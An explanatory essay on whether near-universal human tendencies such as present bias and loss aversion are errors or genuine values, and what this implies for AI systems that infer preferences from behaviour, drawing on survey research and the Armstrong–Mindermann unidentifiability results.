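# Whether Systematic Tendencies Shared by Nearly All Humans Are Errors or Genuine Values

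## What does it mean to call a shared tendency an error or a value?

People tend to favour the present over the future, to dislike risk in predictable ways, and to care how they stand relative to others. These are shared tendencies, meaning regular patterns of choice that researchers find in nearly every population they study, though not in every person. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether such tendencies are errors or part of what people value. The disagreement matters in practice for software that acts on people's behalf and learns what they want from their choices.

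Take a saver who can have $500 today or $550 in 12 months, and who takes the $500. The same saver, choosing between $500 in 12 months and $550 in 24 months, prefers to wait for the $550. Both choices offer $50 for one extra year of waiting, and they differ only in whether that year starts now. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, use this pair of choices as their example of present bias, which means extra weight on what happens now, so that people reverse their plans for the future when the time comes. (Their survey asked about hypothetical payments, so nobody in it had to sit through the second year.)

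Suppose a software assistant manages this saver's money. Because the saver prefers the later $550, the assistant opens a deposit that will pay $550 in 24 months but allows a withdrawal of $500 after 12. Twelve months later, the saver can have the $500 immediately and, still giving extra weight to the present, asks for it. An assistant that treats the extra weight as an error will hold the saver to the plan. It might refuse the withdrawal, or it might have chosen an account without a withdrawal option in the first place. An assistant that treats the extra weight as a value will pay out the $500 and drop the plan. Either approach can do harm. Holding the saver to the plan may withhold money from someone who understood that withdrawing early meant giving up $50 and wanted to do it anyway, while paying out lets the saver lose the $50 they had hoped a year earlier not to lose this way.

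Calling the pattern an error also leaves open which of the two choices is wrong. Economists often treat the patient choice as correct. In a 2016 article on measuring welfare when choices conflict, the economist Douglas Bernheim points out that someone could instead hold that happiness lies in living in the moment, and that people over-intellectualize when they plan ahead. On that view, the deposit was the mistake, and the strict assistant is enforcing it.

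### How a system infers wants from behaviour

The assistant is a value learner, a system that infers what people want from their behaviour or statements and then acts on the result. In most technical work, a value learner tries to infer a reward function, which gives each situation or outcome a number for how much the person wants it. Its evidence is some part of the person's policy, which is a full description of what that person would do in every situation. The saver's policy includes the two choices above, and also what the saver would do with $5,000, or after losing a job.

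*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines the planner as the process, including its biases, that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. In the paper's notation, p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy.

In this notation, the dispute about the saver is over whether the extra weight on the present belongs to R or to p. If it belongs to R, the saver really does want money now more than the same money later, and a competent planner gets it. If it belongs to p, R treats a year's wait the same whenever the year begins, but the planner overweights whatever is immediate. The policy is identical in both cases. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even complete knowledge of a policy cannot determine the reward function behind it. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and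 colleagues, 2026) proves a related result, that a biased user can act exactly like an unbiased user in a different environment. A value learner therefore needs at least one normative assumption, an assumption about what counts as wanting or erring that it cannot get from observing behaviour.

The simplest such assumption is that people make no mistakes. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem in that form: given optimal behaviour, recover the reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning has since come to mean inferring a reward function from observed behaviour generally, optimal or not. Since real people plainly do slip, most later work has replaced perfect choice with noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with random but not systematic mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond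 Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the following version as the most common one in machine learning:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

P(choice) is the probability that the person picks a given option. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so calculating the probabilities requires working out the right-hand side for every option and dividing each result by the total, which makes them add up to one. The reward is the number the reward function gives that option, or its expected value if the outcome is uncertain. The exponential function, exp, keeps every result positive and turns a fixed gap in reward into a fixed ratio of probabilities. The rationality parameter is β. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the option with the highest reward approaches one. If two options differ in reward by 1, the person picks the better one about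 73% of the time when β is 1 and about 95% of the time when β is 3.

A value learner uses this formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. If the saver takes the $500 today on 19 occasions out of 20, a learner that sets β at 3 will infer that the saver's reward for it is about 1 unit higher than for $550 in a year. More observations of the same kind only make the learner more confident. Random slips average out over many choices, but a systematic tendency does not, and the formula cannot distinguish it from a preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. A noisily rational model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

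Developers use the same formula when they train a language model on people's judgments about which of two answers from the model is better. According to Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, developers typically keep β fixed for every person and every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead lower β for a comparison when another language model judges that a bias probably shaped the person's choice. They count loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) and steep discounting of delayed rewards among the biases that can hide what people truly prefer. Applying that classification to the saver would assume from the start that choosing $500 today is an error. Lowering β also only makes that choice weaker evidence of the saver's preferences, without telling the learner what the saver wants instead.

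### Three things "error" can mean

Cohen (2021), in a set of course notes titled *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, writes a decision as choosing the action a that maximises u(g(a)), where g(a) is the action's outcome and u is the utility function that generates the person's choices. A choice can then be faulted in three ways. People can have false beliefs about g, which Cohen calls information friction. They can be right about g and still fail to choose the option that is best by their own standards, which Cohen calls optimization friction. Or a critic can object to u itself and say that the person has the wrong aims, which Cohen calls paternalism.

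Bernheim gives an example of false belief. Norma must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She misremembers what she saw earlier and takes the yellow box because she thinks it holds bananas, which she prefers to apples. If she would have taken the apples after a second look, she has made an error, and we can say so without questioning her taste in fruit. The saver would be making the same kind of error if they preferred the $500 today only because they wrongly expected the bank to fail. Had the expectation been correct, taking the money would have been sensible. Ruggeri and colleagues similarly think it is rational for people in bad financial environments to favour the present.

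A saver who fails by their own standards believes nothing false. They think waiting is better, all things considered, but take the $500 anyway, much as the smoker lights another cigarette. Evans and colleagues treat false beliefs and inconsistency over time as separate departures from good planning, and show how easily an observer can confuse the two. For example, a walker who takes a long route and ends up at a vegetarian café may have been avoiding a doughnut shop on the direct route for fear of giving in, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it had closed.

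The charge of wrong aims is harder to support. It applies to a saver who knows all the facts, thinks the matter over, and still stands by taking the $500. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume denied that such a preference is contrary to reason. He thought a passion is unreasonable only if it assumes the existence of something that does not exist, or leads a person to choose means that will not achieve the end. Otherwise, he wrote, it is not contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledg'd lesser good to my greater". His view therefore covers not only this saver but also someone who takes the $500 while admitting that waiting would be better.

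Hume thought the patient choice still looks like the reasonable one because people mistake calm passions, which cause little disturbance, for reason. In his account, the same good produces a violent passion when it is near and a calm one when it is remote. The saver who plans to wait for the $550 and the saver who takes the $500 are therefore both following a desire, though the first saver's desire is calmer.

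Bernheim, an economist, draws a similar limit. He separates direct judgments, about outcomes that people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about the means to those outcomes. He argues that behavioural research has discredited some indirect judgments but no direct ones. In his view, an analyst who thinks that Norma likes apples too much just has a different opinion about what makes a good life. Not everyone accepts this restriction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, it seems fair to ask whether the reasons behind an aim are good. To judge those reasons, an assistant would need a standard that it could not get from the saver's choices.

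Many disputes about shared tendencies depend on which of these charges someone is making. A critic who calls present bias an error often means that savers fail by their own standards, and cites the abandoned plan as proof. A defender may reply that there is nothing wrong with wanting money now, but the critic may never have said that the savers' aims were wrong. The kind of help that is appropriate also depends on the charge. An assistant can correct a false belief by giving the saver the facts. If the saver already knows that waiting is better, facts will not help much, though a deposit without a withdrawal option might. If the complaint is about the saver's aims, the assistant can only argue against them or override them.

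Showing that someone has failed by their own standards requires some independent way of knowing what those standards are. Bernheim notes that the usual definition of a mistake is circular, because analysts identify mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, then infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. His own definition avoids this with two conditions. The person must have understood the options in a way that conflicts with information they already have, and there must be another available option that they would pick without the misunderstanding. American visitors to Britain who step into the road looking left, although they know that traffic comes from the right, meet both conditions.

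Bernheim's definition so far gives no ground for calling either of the saver's choices a mistake, because both sums and both dates are clear and no one has identified a misunderstanding. The definition is strict enough that it also appears to exclude giving in to temptation, if the person understands the options. Bernheim does count addiction as a source of error, because of evidence that addictive substances disrupt the mechanism by which the brain learns to link cues with later rewards. He does not think the same conclusion applies to every case in which people abandon their plans.

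### Why discounting, risk and status pose different problems

Discounting means valuing a good less the later it comes. A saver who discounts every year at the same rate has no reason to abandon a plan just because time has passed, so a critic of the discounting itself has to object to the saver's aims. If the rate instead depends on how close the good is, the saver can reverse a plan as the good gets closer. Either the earlier or the later choice can then be used as evidence against the other.

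Attitudes to risk are patterns in how people choose among gambles. The usual standard for judging them is expected utility, the rule that a gamble is worth the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Turning down a fair bet fits this rule, since losing $100 can hurt more than winning $100 helps. Other common patterns, such as giving small probabilities too much weight, can violate the axioms, the consistency conditions from which theorists derive the rule. Whether those patterns are errors depends on whether a rational person must follow the axioms, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a rational agent need not comply with expected utility.

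Status concern is caring about one's rank among others, apart from how much one has. A worker may be pleased with a $2,000 raise until they learn that everyone else got $4,000. This worker can have no false beliefs, rank every combination of their own pay and other people's, keep to that ranking for years, and obey every axiom. A critic who calls the concern an error will therefore usually have to say that the aim is wrong. A value learner that serves many people faces a further difficulty, because it can raise one worker's rank only by lowering someone else's.

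## How widely are these tendencies shared, and does that count for either answer?

Until recently, most evidence on how people discount money came from Western volunteers, so a sceptic could explain the saver's behaviour as a local habit. Ruggeri and colleagues looked for the same behaviour among 13,629 people in 61 countries that together have about 76% of the world's population.

Every participant first chose between about 10% of the average monthly household income in their country now and 110% of that sum in 12 months. For Americans, the choice was $500 now or $550 later. Anyone who took the early money saw the later sum rise to $600 and then, if they still would not wait, to $750. Anyone who waited saw it fall to $510 and then to $505. The researchers repeated these questions with payments owed instead of gains, and again with gains ten times as large.

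Further questions, adjusted to each person's earlier answers, tested for anomalies, or changes of choice that the standard theory of discounting does not predict. Present bias is one of the four main anomalies. Another is taking $500 sooner over $550 later, but waiting for $5,500 rather than taking $5,000 sooner. People also tend to discount gains more than losses, and to answer differently when the extra $50 is described as a reward for waiting than when it is described as a charge for getting the money early.

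Overall, 54% of participants showed at least one anomaly, 33% showed more than one, and only 2% showed four. Rates for the four main anomalies ranged from 13.8% for the effect of larger sums to 40.1% for the gap between gains and losses. Present bias falls within that range, so only a minority of participants showed it, though it appeared in every country. Ruggeri and colleagues call discounting "globalizable (though not universal)".

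Some of the 46% who showed no anomaly may have been impatient, since someone who takes the early money every time never reverses a plan. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that this may be why people in worse financial circumstances choose more consistently. Where inflation was higher, participants discounted more steeply overall but showed present bias less often. A value learner that looked only for reversals would not flag some of the most impatient people in the sample.

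People varied more within countries than between them. On a scale from 0 (always waits for gains and pays debts early) to 19 (never waits for gains and always puts off debts), national averages ran from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. But differences between countries accounted for no more than 20% of the variation in scores, and only 8% of the variation in present bias.

The sample has weaknesses. The team recruited mostly online, partly by posting in discussions of news articles, and reached people who were younger and better educated than average. They also discarded nearly half of the 25,877 responses, mainly because people failed an attention check, rushed, or didn't finish the survey. The use of hypothetical payments may matter less. In *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) compared survey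 answers with choices for real money among 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Hypothetical versions of the paid choices predicted behaviour better than any other kind of question. Students' descriptions of themselves as patient or willing to take risks predicted it less well, and the statistical analysis grouped them separately from the paid choices. A value learner that draws on both what people say about themselves and what they do may therefore be treating two different things as one.

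Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, had a better sample, with about 80,000 people chosen to represent the populations of 76 countries. Participants answered five linked questions in which they chose between money today and money in 12 months, assuming no inflation, and five in which they chose between a sure payment and an even chance of a larger one. They also rated their own patience and willingness to take risks. Only 13.5% of the variation in patience and 9.0% of the variation in risk taking lay between countries. As in the 61-country study, most of the variation was within countries, but these figures cannot show whether people in general are too impatient. Falk and colleagues set the world average at zero, so the scores only measure people's patience relative to one another. The questions also couldn't test whether people would reverse a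 plan, because the earlier payment was always today.

National averages still differ. The ten most patient countries in the survey are all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world. Becker, Borner and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, combined this survey with others and pointed to evidence that people pass such differences on through culture. According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a blog summary of their work, the combined data cover 116 countries, and populations whose ancestors separated longer ago differ more in patience and risk taking. Cultural transmission does not establish that patience is a value, because parents and neighbours hand down superstitions as well as ideals.

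Even Ruggeri and colleagues, who gathered the data, describe favouring the present as both rational and flawed. They defended it as rational in a bad financial environment, but wrote in a post introducing the same study that unstable economic environments make a "flawed financial decision" more likely.

### Risk, losses and a group without the usual bias

Much of what economists believe about attitudes to risk goes back to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now. They are also loss averse and give excess weight to small probabilities. Kahneman and Tversky had questioned students and university staff in three countries. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri and another large team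 put most of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They replicated the results for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions that support the theory, though the effects were often weaker.

Loss aversion is the part of the theory that matters most for a value learner. Researchers express it as λ, the ratio of the weight a person gives a loss to the weight they give an equal gain. Someone with a λ of 2 who otherwise values every dollar equally will accept a coin flip that could lose them $100 only if it could also win them at least $200. A λ of 1 means gains and losses count equally, and people with a λ below 1 are loss tolerant.

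*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates of λ, the weight people give losses relative to gains, from 150 articles and put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 1.820 and 2.102. An earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), reported that about 94% of the estimates were above 1, which indicates loss aversion. Many of those estimates are averages for a whole group, so a good many people could still be loss-tolerant. Brown and colleagues also had no control over which results researchers wrote up and journals accepted. They mention a smaller analysis by other researchers, who reanalysed the raw data behind 19 estimates and found a λ of only 1.31.

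A more serious challenge came from Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), a team that included Brown's co-author Colin Camerer. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, they offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a bet with an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The bet loses a dollar on average, yet 60% took it, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. The 87 experts they asked to predict the results were nearly right about the students, but expected only 30% of the general public to accept.

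The public had no general taste for gambling, since only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 to a sure $5.90 when they had nothing to lose. Chapman and colleagues used longer series of questions in three surveys, with 3,000 people in all, and estimated that about half of American adults are loss tolerant. They suspect that earlier researchers missed this because they mostly tested students. Some earlier researchers also asked questions that could hardly reveal loss tolerance. One large study of the general population offered 56 lotteries, none of which had a negative average payoff.

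If Chapman and colleagues are right, loss aversion is common but far from universal, even within one rich country. An assistant that assumed everyone has a λ of about 2 would treat the majority who took the $10 bet as mistaken.

As a group, the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, lack a familiar bias called the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. Economists often explain this effect by loss aversion, since giving the thing up feels like a loss. In the classic experiment, people given either a mug or a chocolate bar kept what they had about 90% of the time. Because the items were assigned at random, about half the people should have swapped if ownership made no difference.

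Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, tested 91 Hadza adults for the effect by giving them packets of biscuits, and then cigarette lighters, that they could swap. Those who lived near a village that tourists visit, where they sell bows and arrows and buy food, swapped only 25% of the time. Those who lived in places that tourists rarely reach swapped 53% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. The researchers also had some participants choose while both items lay on the ground, and found that holding the item made no difference. Results were also similar for food and lighters.

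Because geography largely decides where tourists go, and the two groups are otherwise much alike, Apicella and colleagues attribute the difference to contact with the outside world. They caution against crediting markets in particular, since the same contact brought new goods and a chance to watch how Westerners behave. The isolated Hadza own little and share almost everything, and anyone with two knives can expect others to ask for one. Caring less about keeping a particular object may therefore be part of how they think people should live, rather than freedom from an error. The experiment shows that the endowment effect is not fixed in human nature, but it does not show whether the Hadza near the village acquired a mistake or a new attachment.

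### Can everyone be wrong?

Suppose researchers did find a tendency in every person they tested. In 1981, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (not the Cohen of the course notes on welfare) gave an argument that seems to protect such a tendency from criticism. His article, *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, was about logic and probability, but its reasoning can extend to choice.

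Cohen thought that theorists ultimately derive the norms of good reasoning from intuitions, which are people's untutored inclinations to accept one inference and reject another, by working them into a consistent system. The norms cannot be observed in the physical world, and any attempt to prove them has to use some of them. A psychologist describing ordinary people's ability to reason, which Cohen called their competence, has to start from the same intuitions, much as a linguist works out the grammar of a language by asking native speakers which sentences sound right. Cohen concluded that the account of how people ought to reason and the account of how they are able to reason must agree, because both rest on the same evidence. People still make mistakes when they are tired or when a question misleads them, but he regarded these as failures of performance, like slips of the tongue, and denied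 that any experiment could show the underlying competence to be faulty.

The argument applies to risk in roughly this way. Theorists accept the axioms behind expected utility because those axioms seem right to them. If nearly everyone who considers a certain pair of gambles finds the common pattern of choice right, then a theorist who calls it irrational is using one intuition to dismiss another that has more support, and needs a reason to favor the first.

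Cohen's argument does not establish that whatever everyone does is rational, because it applies only to what people find acceptable, and people often do things they do not find acceptable. Almost everyone who types makes mistakes that they would correct on sight. If savers everywhere broke into their deposits and regretted it, Cohen could count every withdrawal as a failure of performance. But the saver also has two conflicting intuitions, one in favour of waiting when the choice is a year away and one in favour of taking the money when it is available today, and the argument does not establish which of them belongs to competence.

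The philosopher Stephen Stich argued against the claim that intuitions make a norm correct. In 1980 he and the psychologist Richard Nisbett pointed to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is due after a run of reds on a roulette wheel. Some people bet this way and endorse the principle when they think about it, and it may fit well with their other beliefs about chance. By Cohen's standard it would then be a sound rule for them. Stich thought this absurd, and concluded that a rule can agree with people's considered intuitions and still be a bad rule.

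A defender of Cohen can answer that such gamblers have not thought hard enough. They presumably also believe that a roulette wheel has no memory, and if they put the two beliefs side by side they would give one up. This may be true. But it moves the test from what people accept to what they would accept after more thought, and a tendency could be universal today and fail that test tomorrow. (Experimenters have since tried to find out how often people do change their minds in this way.)

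Edward Stein made a related objection in *Without Good Reason* (1996). He argued that norms of reasoning have to fit philosophical and scientific theories as well as intuitions about cases, so the norms may imply that some of those intuitions are wrong. A description of human competence has to capture how people reason, whether or not they reason well. On Stein's view, the norms and the description could match, but nothing guarantees it.

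In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in forked tails. A very large majority of people see the lines as unequal, and knowing about the illusion does not make it go away, but the lines are still equal. Psychologists who study judgment often describe biases as illusions of this kind. By that analogy, a tendency found everywhere could be an error that everyone shares because everyone has a similar brain.

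The analogy with the line illusion has a limit, though. Anyone who doubts that the lines are equal can measure them with a ruler. The gambler's fallacy can also be checked, by counting how often black follows a run of reds. Nobody has a similar test for how much a person should care about next year. Parents almost everywhere care more for their own children than for a stranger's, and few people would call that an illusion merely because it is so common. The line illusion and parents' love are both about as widely shared as anything psychologists study. They differ because we have an independent check on the length of a line, and we do not usually think that love for one's children needs one.

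### Why more people do not help

Engineers use the term "demonstrators" for the people whose behaviour a system learns from. Watching many demonstrators instead of one can help a value learner remove random slips, such as pressing the wrong button, because these tend to cancel out.

Averaging works only when the errors are unrelated to one another. Suppose that people really care about a benefit a year from now exactly as much as about the same benefit today, so that the true weight on next year is 1. Suppose also that a distortion common to everybody multiplies this weight by 0.7 whenever they choose. The learner estimates the weight from each person's choices, and each estimate also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3:

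estimate = 0.7 × 1 + noise

With 1,000 people, the standard error of the average is the noise, 0.3, divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.01, so the average will almost certainly fall between 0.67 and 0.73. With a million people, the standard error would fall to 0.0003, but the average would still be 0.7, because averaging reduces the noise without changing the factor of 0.7.

More data makes a learner that allows only for random mistakes more confident in the wrong answer. After watching one person, it would estimate the weight at 0.7, give or take 0.3, so the true weight could well be 1. After 1,000 people, the true weight would be about 30 standard errors from the estimate, and the learner would rule it out.

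The learner also cannot tell from the average that anything is wrong. If the distortion did not exist and people gave next year a weight of 0.7, the 1,000 demonstrators would produce the same figures, and the learner's answer would be correct. A true weight of 0.875 with a distortion of 0.8 would also fit, because the data determine only the product of the two numbers.

Agreement among demonstrators cannot test whether a shared tendency is an error or a value. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Suppose that 90% of people would take the early money if their impatience were a value, and that 90% would also take it if their impatience were a shared error. Each person who takes the money then multiplies the odds between the two explanations by 0.9/0.9, which is 1, so even a thousand such people leave the odds unchanged.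 Anyone who infers from a tendency's universality that it must be part of human values, or that it must be a flaw in the human brain, is relying on something other than the agreement.

### What differences between people can show

If people differ, a learner can compare their choices and circumstances. With inflation at 10% a year, $550 in 12 months buys what $500 buys today, so a saver who takes the $500 now loses no purchasing power. Where prices are stable, the same choice is much stronger evidence of how the saver feels about waiting. Ruggeri and colleagues found especially steep discounting of gains in countries with severe hyperinflation. A learner with data from several countries could attribute some of that impatience to prices before judging whether the rest was an error. If everyone it learned from lived with the same rate of inflation, it could not separate the effect of inflation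 from people's attitudes to waiting.

Keith Stanovich and Richard West proposed using differences in ability to judge whether a common answer is an error. In *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000), they compared students' answers to well-known reasoning problems with their scores on the SAT, the American college admission test. On many problems, most students gave an answer that the standard theory counts as wrong, but those with higher scores were more likely to give the standard answer. Students who did well on one problem also tended to do well on others. This is hard for Cohen to explain, because random failures of performance should not be correlated across problems. The results also suggest that people would abandon the majority's answer if they understood the problem better. But on some problems about combining a general statistic with evidence about a particular case, the association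 with SAT scores disappeared or reversed. Stanovich and West took such results as a hint that the experimenters, rather than the students, might have been using the wrong norm.

The method is appealing because it does not require deciding in advance who is right, but its results on discounting and risk are mixed. Falk and colleagues found that people who rate themselves as good at maths are more patient and more willing to take risks. They may see more clearly that $50 on $500 is a good return, or their skill may have earned them enough that they do not need $500 this month. In the second case, their patience does not show that less patient people are making a mistake. Chapman and colleagues found that abler Americans were less averse to risk when they could only gain, but more averse to losses. They concluded that when losses are possible, both the more and the less able depart from the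 usual standard of rationality, in opposite directions. If so, less able people who copied the abler group would still depart from that standard.

Someone who reasons well is a better guide to whether a conclusion follows or what a bet will pay on average, but it is much less obvious that they are a better guide to how much a person should mind losing.

Suppose the distortion affects only 500 of the 1,000 demonstrators. The overall average is then 0.85, a weight that describes neither group. If the learner can tell the groups apart, perhaps because one lives near a market and the other does not, it will find averages of 0.7 and 1.0. The standard error on the difference is about 0.02, so the learner can be sure the gap is real. But it cannot work out from the averages whether the two groups want the same thing. If they do, at least one group is choosing badly, and the learner can look for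 false beliefs or misunderstandings that only one group has, but if they want different things, there may be no error to find.

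## Why can behaviour alone not settle the question?

Neither studying more people nor studying one person more closely separates errors from values. To show this, Armstrong and Mindermann give the learner everything that observation could supply, including how each action leads to new situations and the person's whole policy. The learner can already predict every choice the saver would make, even in any possible experiment, so further watching would teach it nothing. It must still split the policy π into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π, and any pair that satisfies this equation is compatible with the policy.

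### Any wants fit any behaviour

The paper's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner p that ignores its input and always produces the policy π, so p(R) = π for every reward function R. Given a strange enough planner, a saver who hates money or one who cares only about the colour of banknotes could have made exactly the choices our saver made.

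By the same theorem, any planner that can produce the policy will do so under some reward function. An analyst who insists that the saver is perfectly rational can therefore always find wants that fit the saver's behaviour.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best choices unchanged, but this is harmless because the ranking of outcomes stays the same. A learner may also have seen too few situations to tell two reward functions apart. If the person always chooses optimally, watching them in enough different environments solves that problem. More environments don't help when the person's rationality is unknown, because a planner that ignores its input fits the new environments just as well. Armstrong and Mindermann treat their theorem as an instance of Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra assumption.

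### Four explanations of the same saver

Suppose the saver chooses as if comparing dollar amounts, with 100 added to any sum available immediately. The $500 today then counts as 600 and beats $550 in 12 months. When both payments are in the future, neither gets the extra 100, so $550 in 24 months beats $500 in 12. After 12 months, the $500 in the deposit is available immediately, counts as 600, and beats waiting for the $550. At least four planner-reward pairs produce these three choices.

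| Explanation | What the saver wants (R) | How the saver chooses (p) | What would serve the saver who asks for the $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, values the present | Each dollar counts as 1, plus 100 for money on the spot | Picks the option with the highest reward | Paying out |
| Patient, with a biased planner | Each dollar counts as 1, whenever it comes | Adds 100 to money on the spot, then picks the highest total | Keeping the deposit |
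| Indifferent | Every outcome counts as 0 | Makes these choices whatever the reward function is | Nothing makes any difference |
| Anti-rational | The rational saver's rewards with a minus sign | Picks the option with the lowest reward | Refusing, and ideally losing the money altogether |

The top two rows are the positions that economists and philosophers defend. The other two are absurd, but a learner cannot recognise this unless someone builds in an assumption that rules them out.

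Anyone who knows p and R can work out π, but not the other way round. Picking out one of the four explanations takes two bits of information, the answers to two yes-or-no questions. The policy contains neither answer, so a normative assumption has to supply both. Real people's behaviour has far more than four possible explanations, so much more than two bits of information is missing.

### How much can go wrong

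An assistant that cannot tell which explanation is right might look for a cautious course that does tolerably well under all of them. The usual measure of failure is regret:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Here π is the assistant's policy, V(π, R) is the total reward it earns on average for a saver with reward function R, and V*(R) is the most that any policy could earn on average. When the saver asks for the $500, refusing gives the rational saver 600 − 550 = 50 less reward than paying out would, and paying out gives the patient saver 550 − 500 = 50 less than refusing would. An assistant that decides by tossing a coin has an expected regret of 25 in either case, half the regret of making the wrong choice.

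For any policy, there is a reward function under which the policy's regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved this in 2017 for learners that receive a corrupted reward signal, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to a learner that does not know the reward function at all.

Every reward function R has an opposite, −R, and whatever a policy earns under R, it loses under −R. The policy's regrets under the two therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for R, so at least one of the regrets must be half that gap or more.

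This bound describes the worst case. An assistant with good reason to think −R is unlikely can do much better, but by the first theorem, that reason cannot come from the saver's behaviour.

### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

Scientists often face rival hypotheses that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Results like the first theorem normally stop being a problem once a learner adopts this preference. The paper's main claim is that the problem remains in this case even with a preference for simplicity.

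Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. They then describe three pairs that they call degenerate:

- The indifferent planner, which produces π regardless, together with a reward of 0 for everything.
- A greedy planner, which takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, together with a reward function that gives 1 to the action π prescribes and 0 to every other action.
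- The greedy pair with both signs reversed, so that the prescribed action earns −1 and the planner picks the lowest reward.

Each of these contains a copy of the policy and almost nothing else, so a program for it needs only a program for π and a few extra lines. No compatible pair can be much simpler than that, because anyone who has a pair can get π from it in one easy step, by running p on R. If c is the length of the few extra lines, then

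K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

where K stands for Kolmogorov complexity. A learner that looks for the simplest explanation will therefore find all three degenerate pairs at or near the top of its list. If it settled on the greedy pair, it would conclude that the saver wants to do exactly what the saver does at every moment, and it would count every shared tendency as a value.

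A second result is that every sensible account of the saver has a counterpart, about equally simple, in which the saver wants the exact opposite and errs in a way that produces the same behaviour. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then proceeds as p would. The two reversals cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Reversing a sign takes very little code, so (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ in complexity by at most c.

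Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results assuming only that the programming language has short programs for the few operations involved. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation a sensible person would give is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they offer several arguments for this.

One argument is that biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to give the size of each effect. This argument is not enough by itself, because the policy already includes what each person would pay for chocolate after seeing each number. The sensible explanation adds a judgement about which part of the payment is error.

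Their better argument is that such verdicts depend on who gives them. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people in 1974 about the Allais paradox, a puzzle involving gambles, the participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A planner-reward pair that matches one person's judgment therefore contains information about the judge as well as the person being judged. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. They call this failure indicative but not a proof.

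If the conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity might rule out the indifferent saver. But whether or not the conjecture is true, that preference gives no principled reason to favour the patient saver over the twin who wants the opposite.

### Does the choice of programming language matter?

The main technical weakness of the argument is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every other pair needs an enormous program. The simplicity results are false in that language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. However, a designer would have to know the sensible explanation already to favour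 it in this way, so the language would contain the normative assumption that the learner was supposed to do without.

Even in an ordinary programming language, two hypotheses that are about equally simple can differ greatly in probability. The standard way to convert simplicity into probability is to halve a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit in its program, so a difference of only 10 bits makes the shorter hypothesis about 1,000 times as likely. A learner could therefore end up confident that the saver wants money, or confident that the saver wants to lose it. The theorem does not settle which, and the answer would depend on details of the language that have nothing to do with the saver.

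Other measures of simplicity do not obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent pair stays near the minimum complexity if the measure also counts running time, and that the greedy pairs do too if the planner can read the reward function's code. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest, dividing the complexity between planner and reward function in whatever proportion is required. This argument is plausible, but it does not prove the result for every possible measure.

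### The discount factor in econometrics

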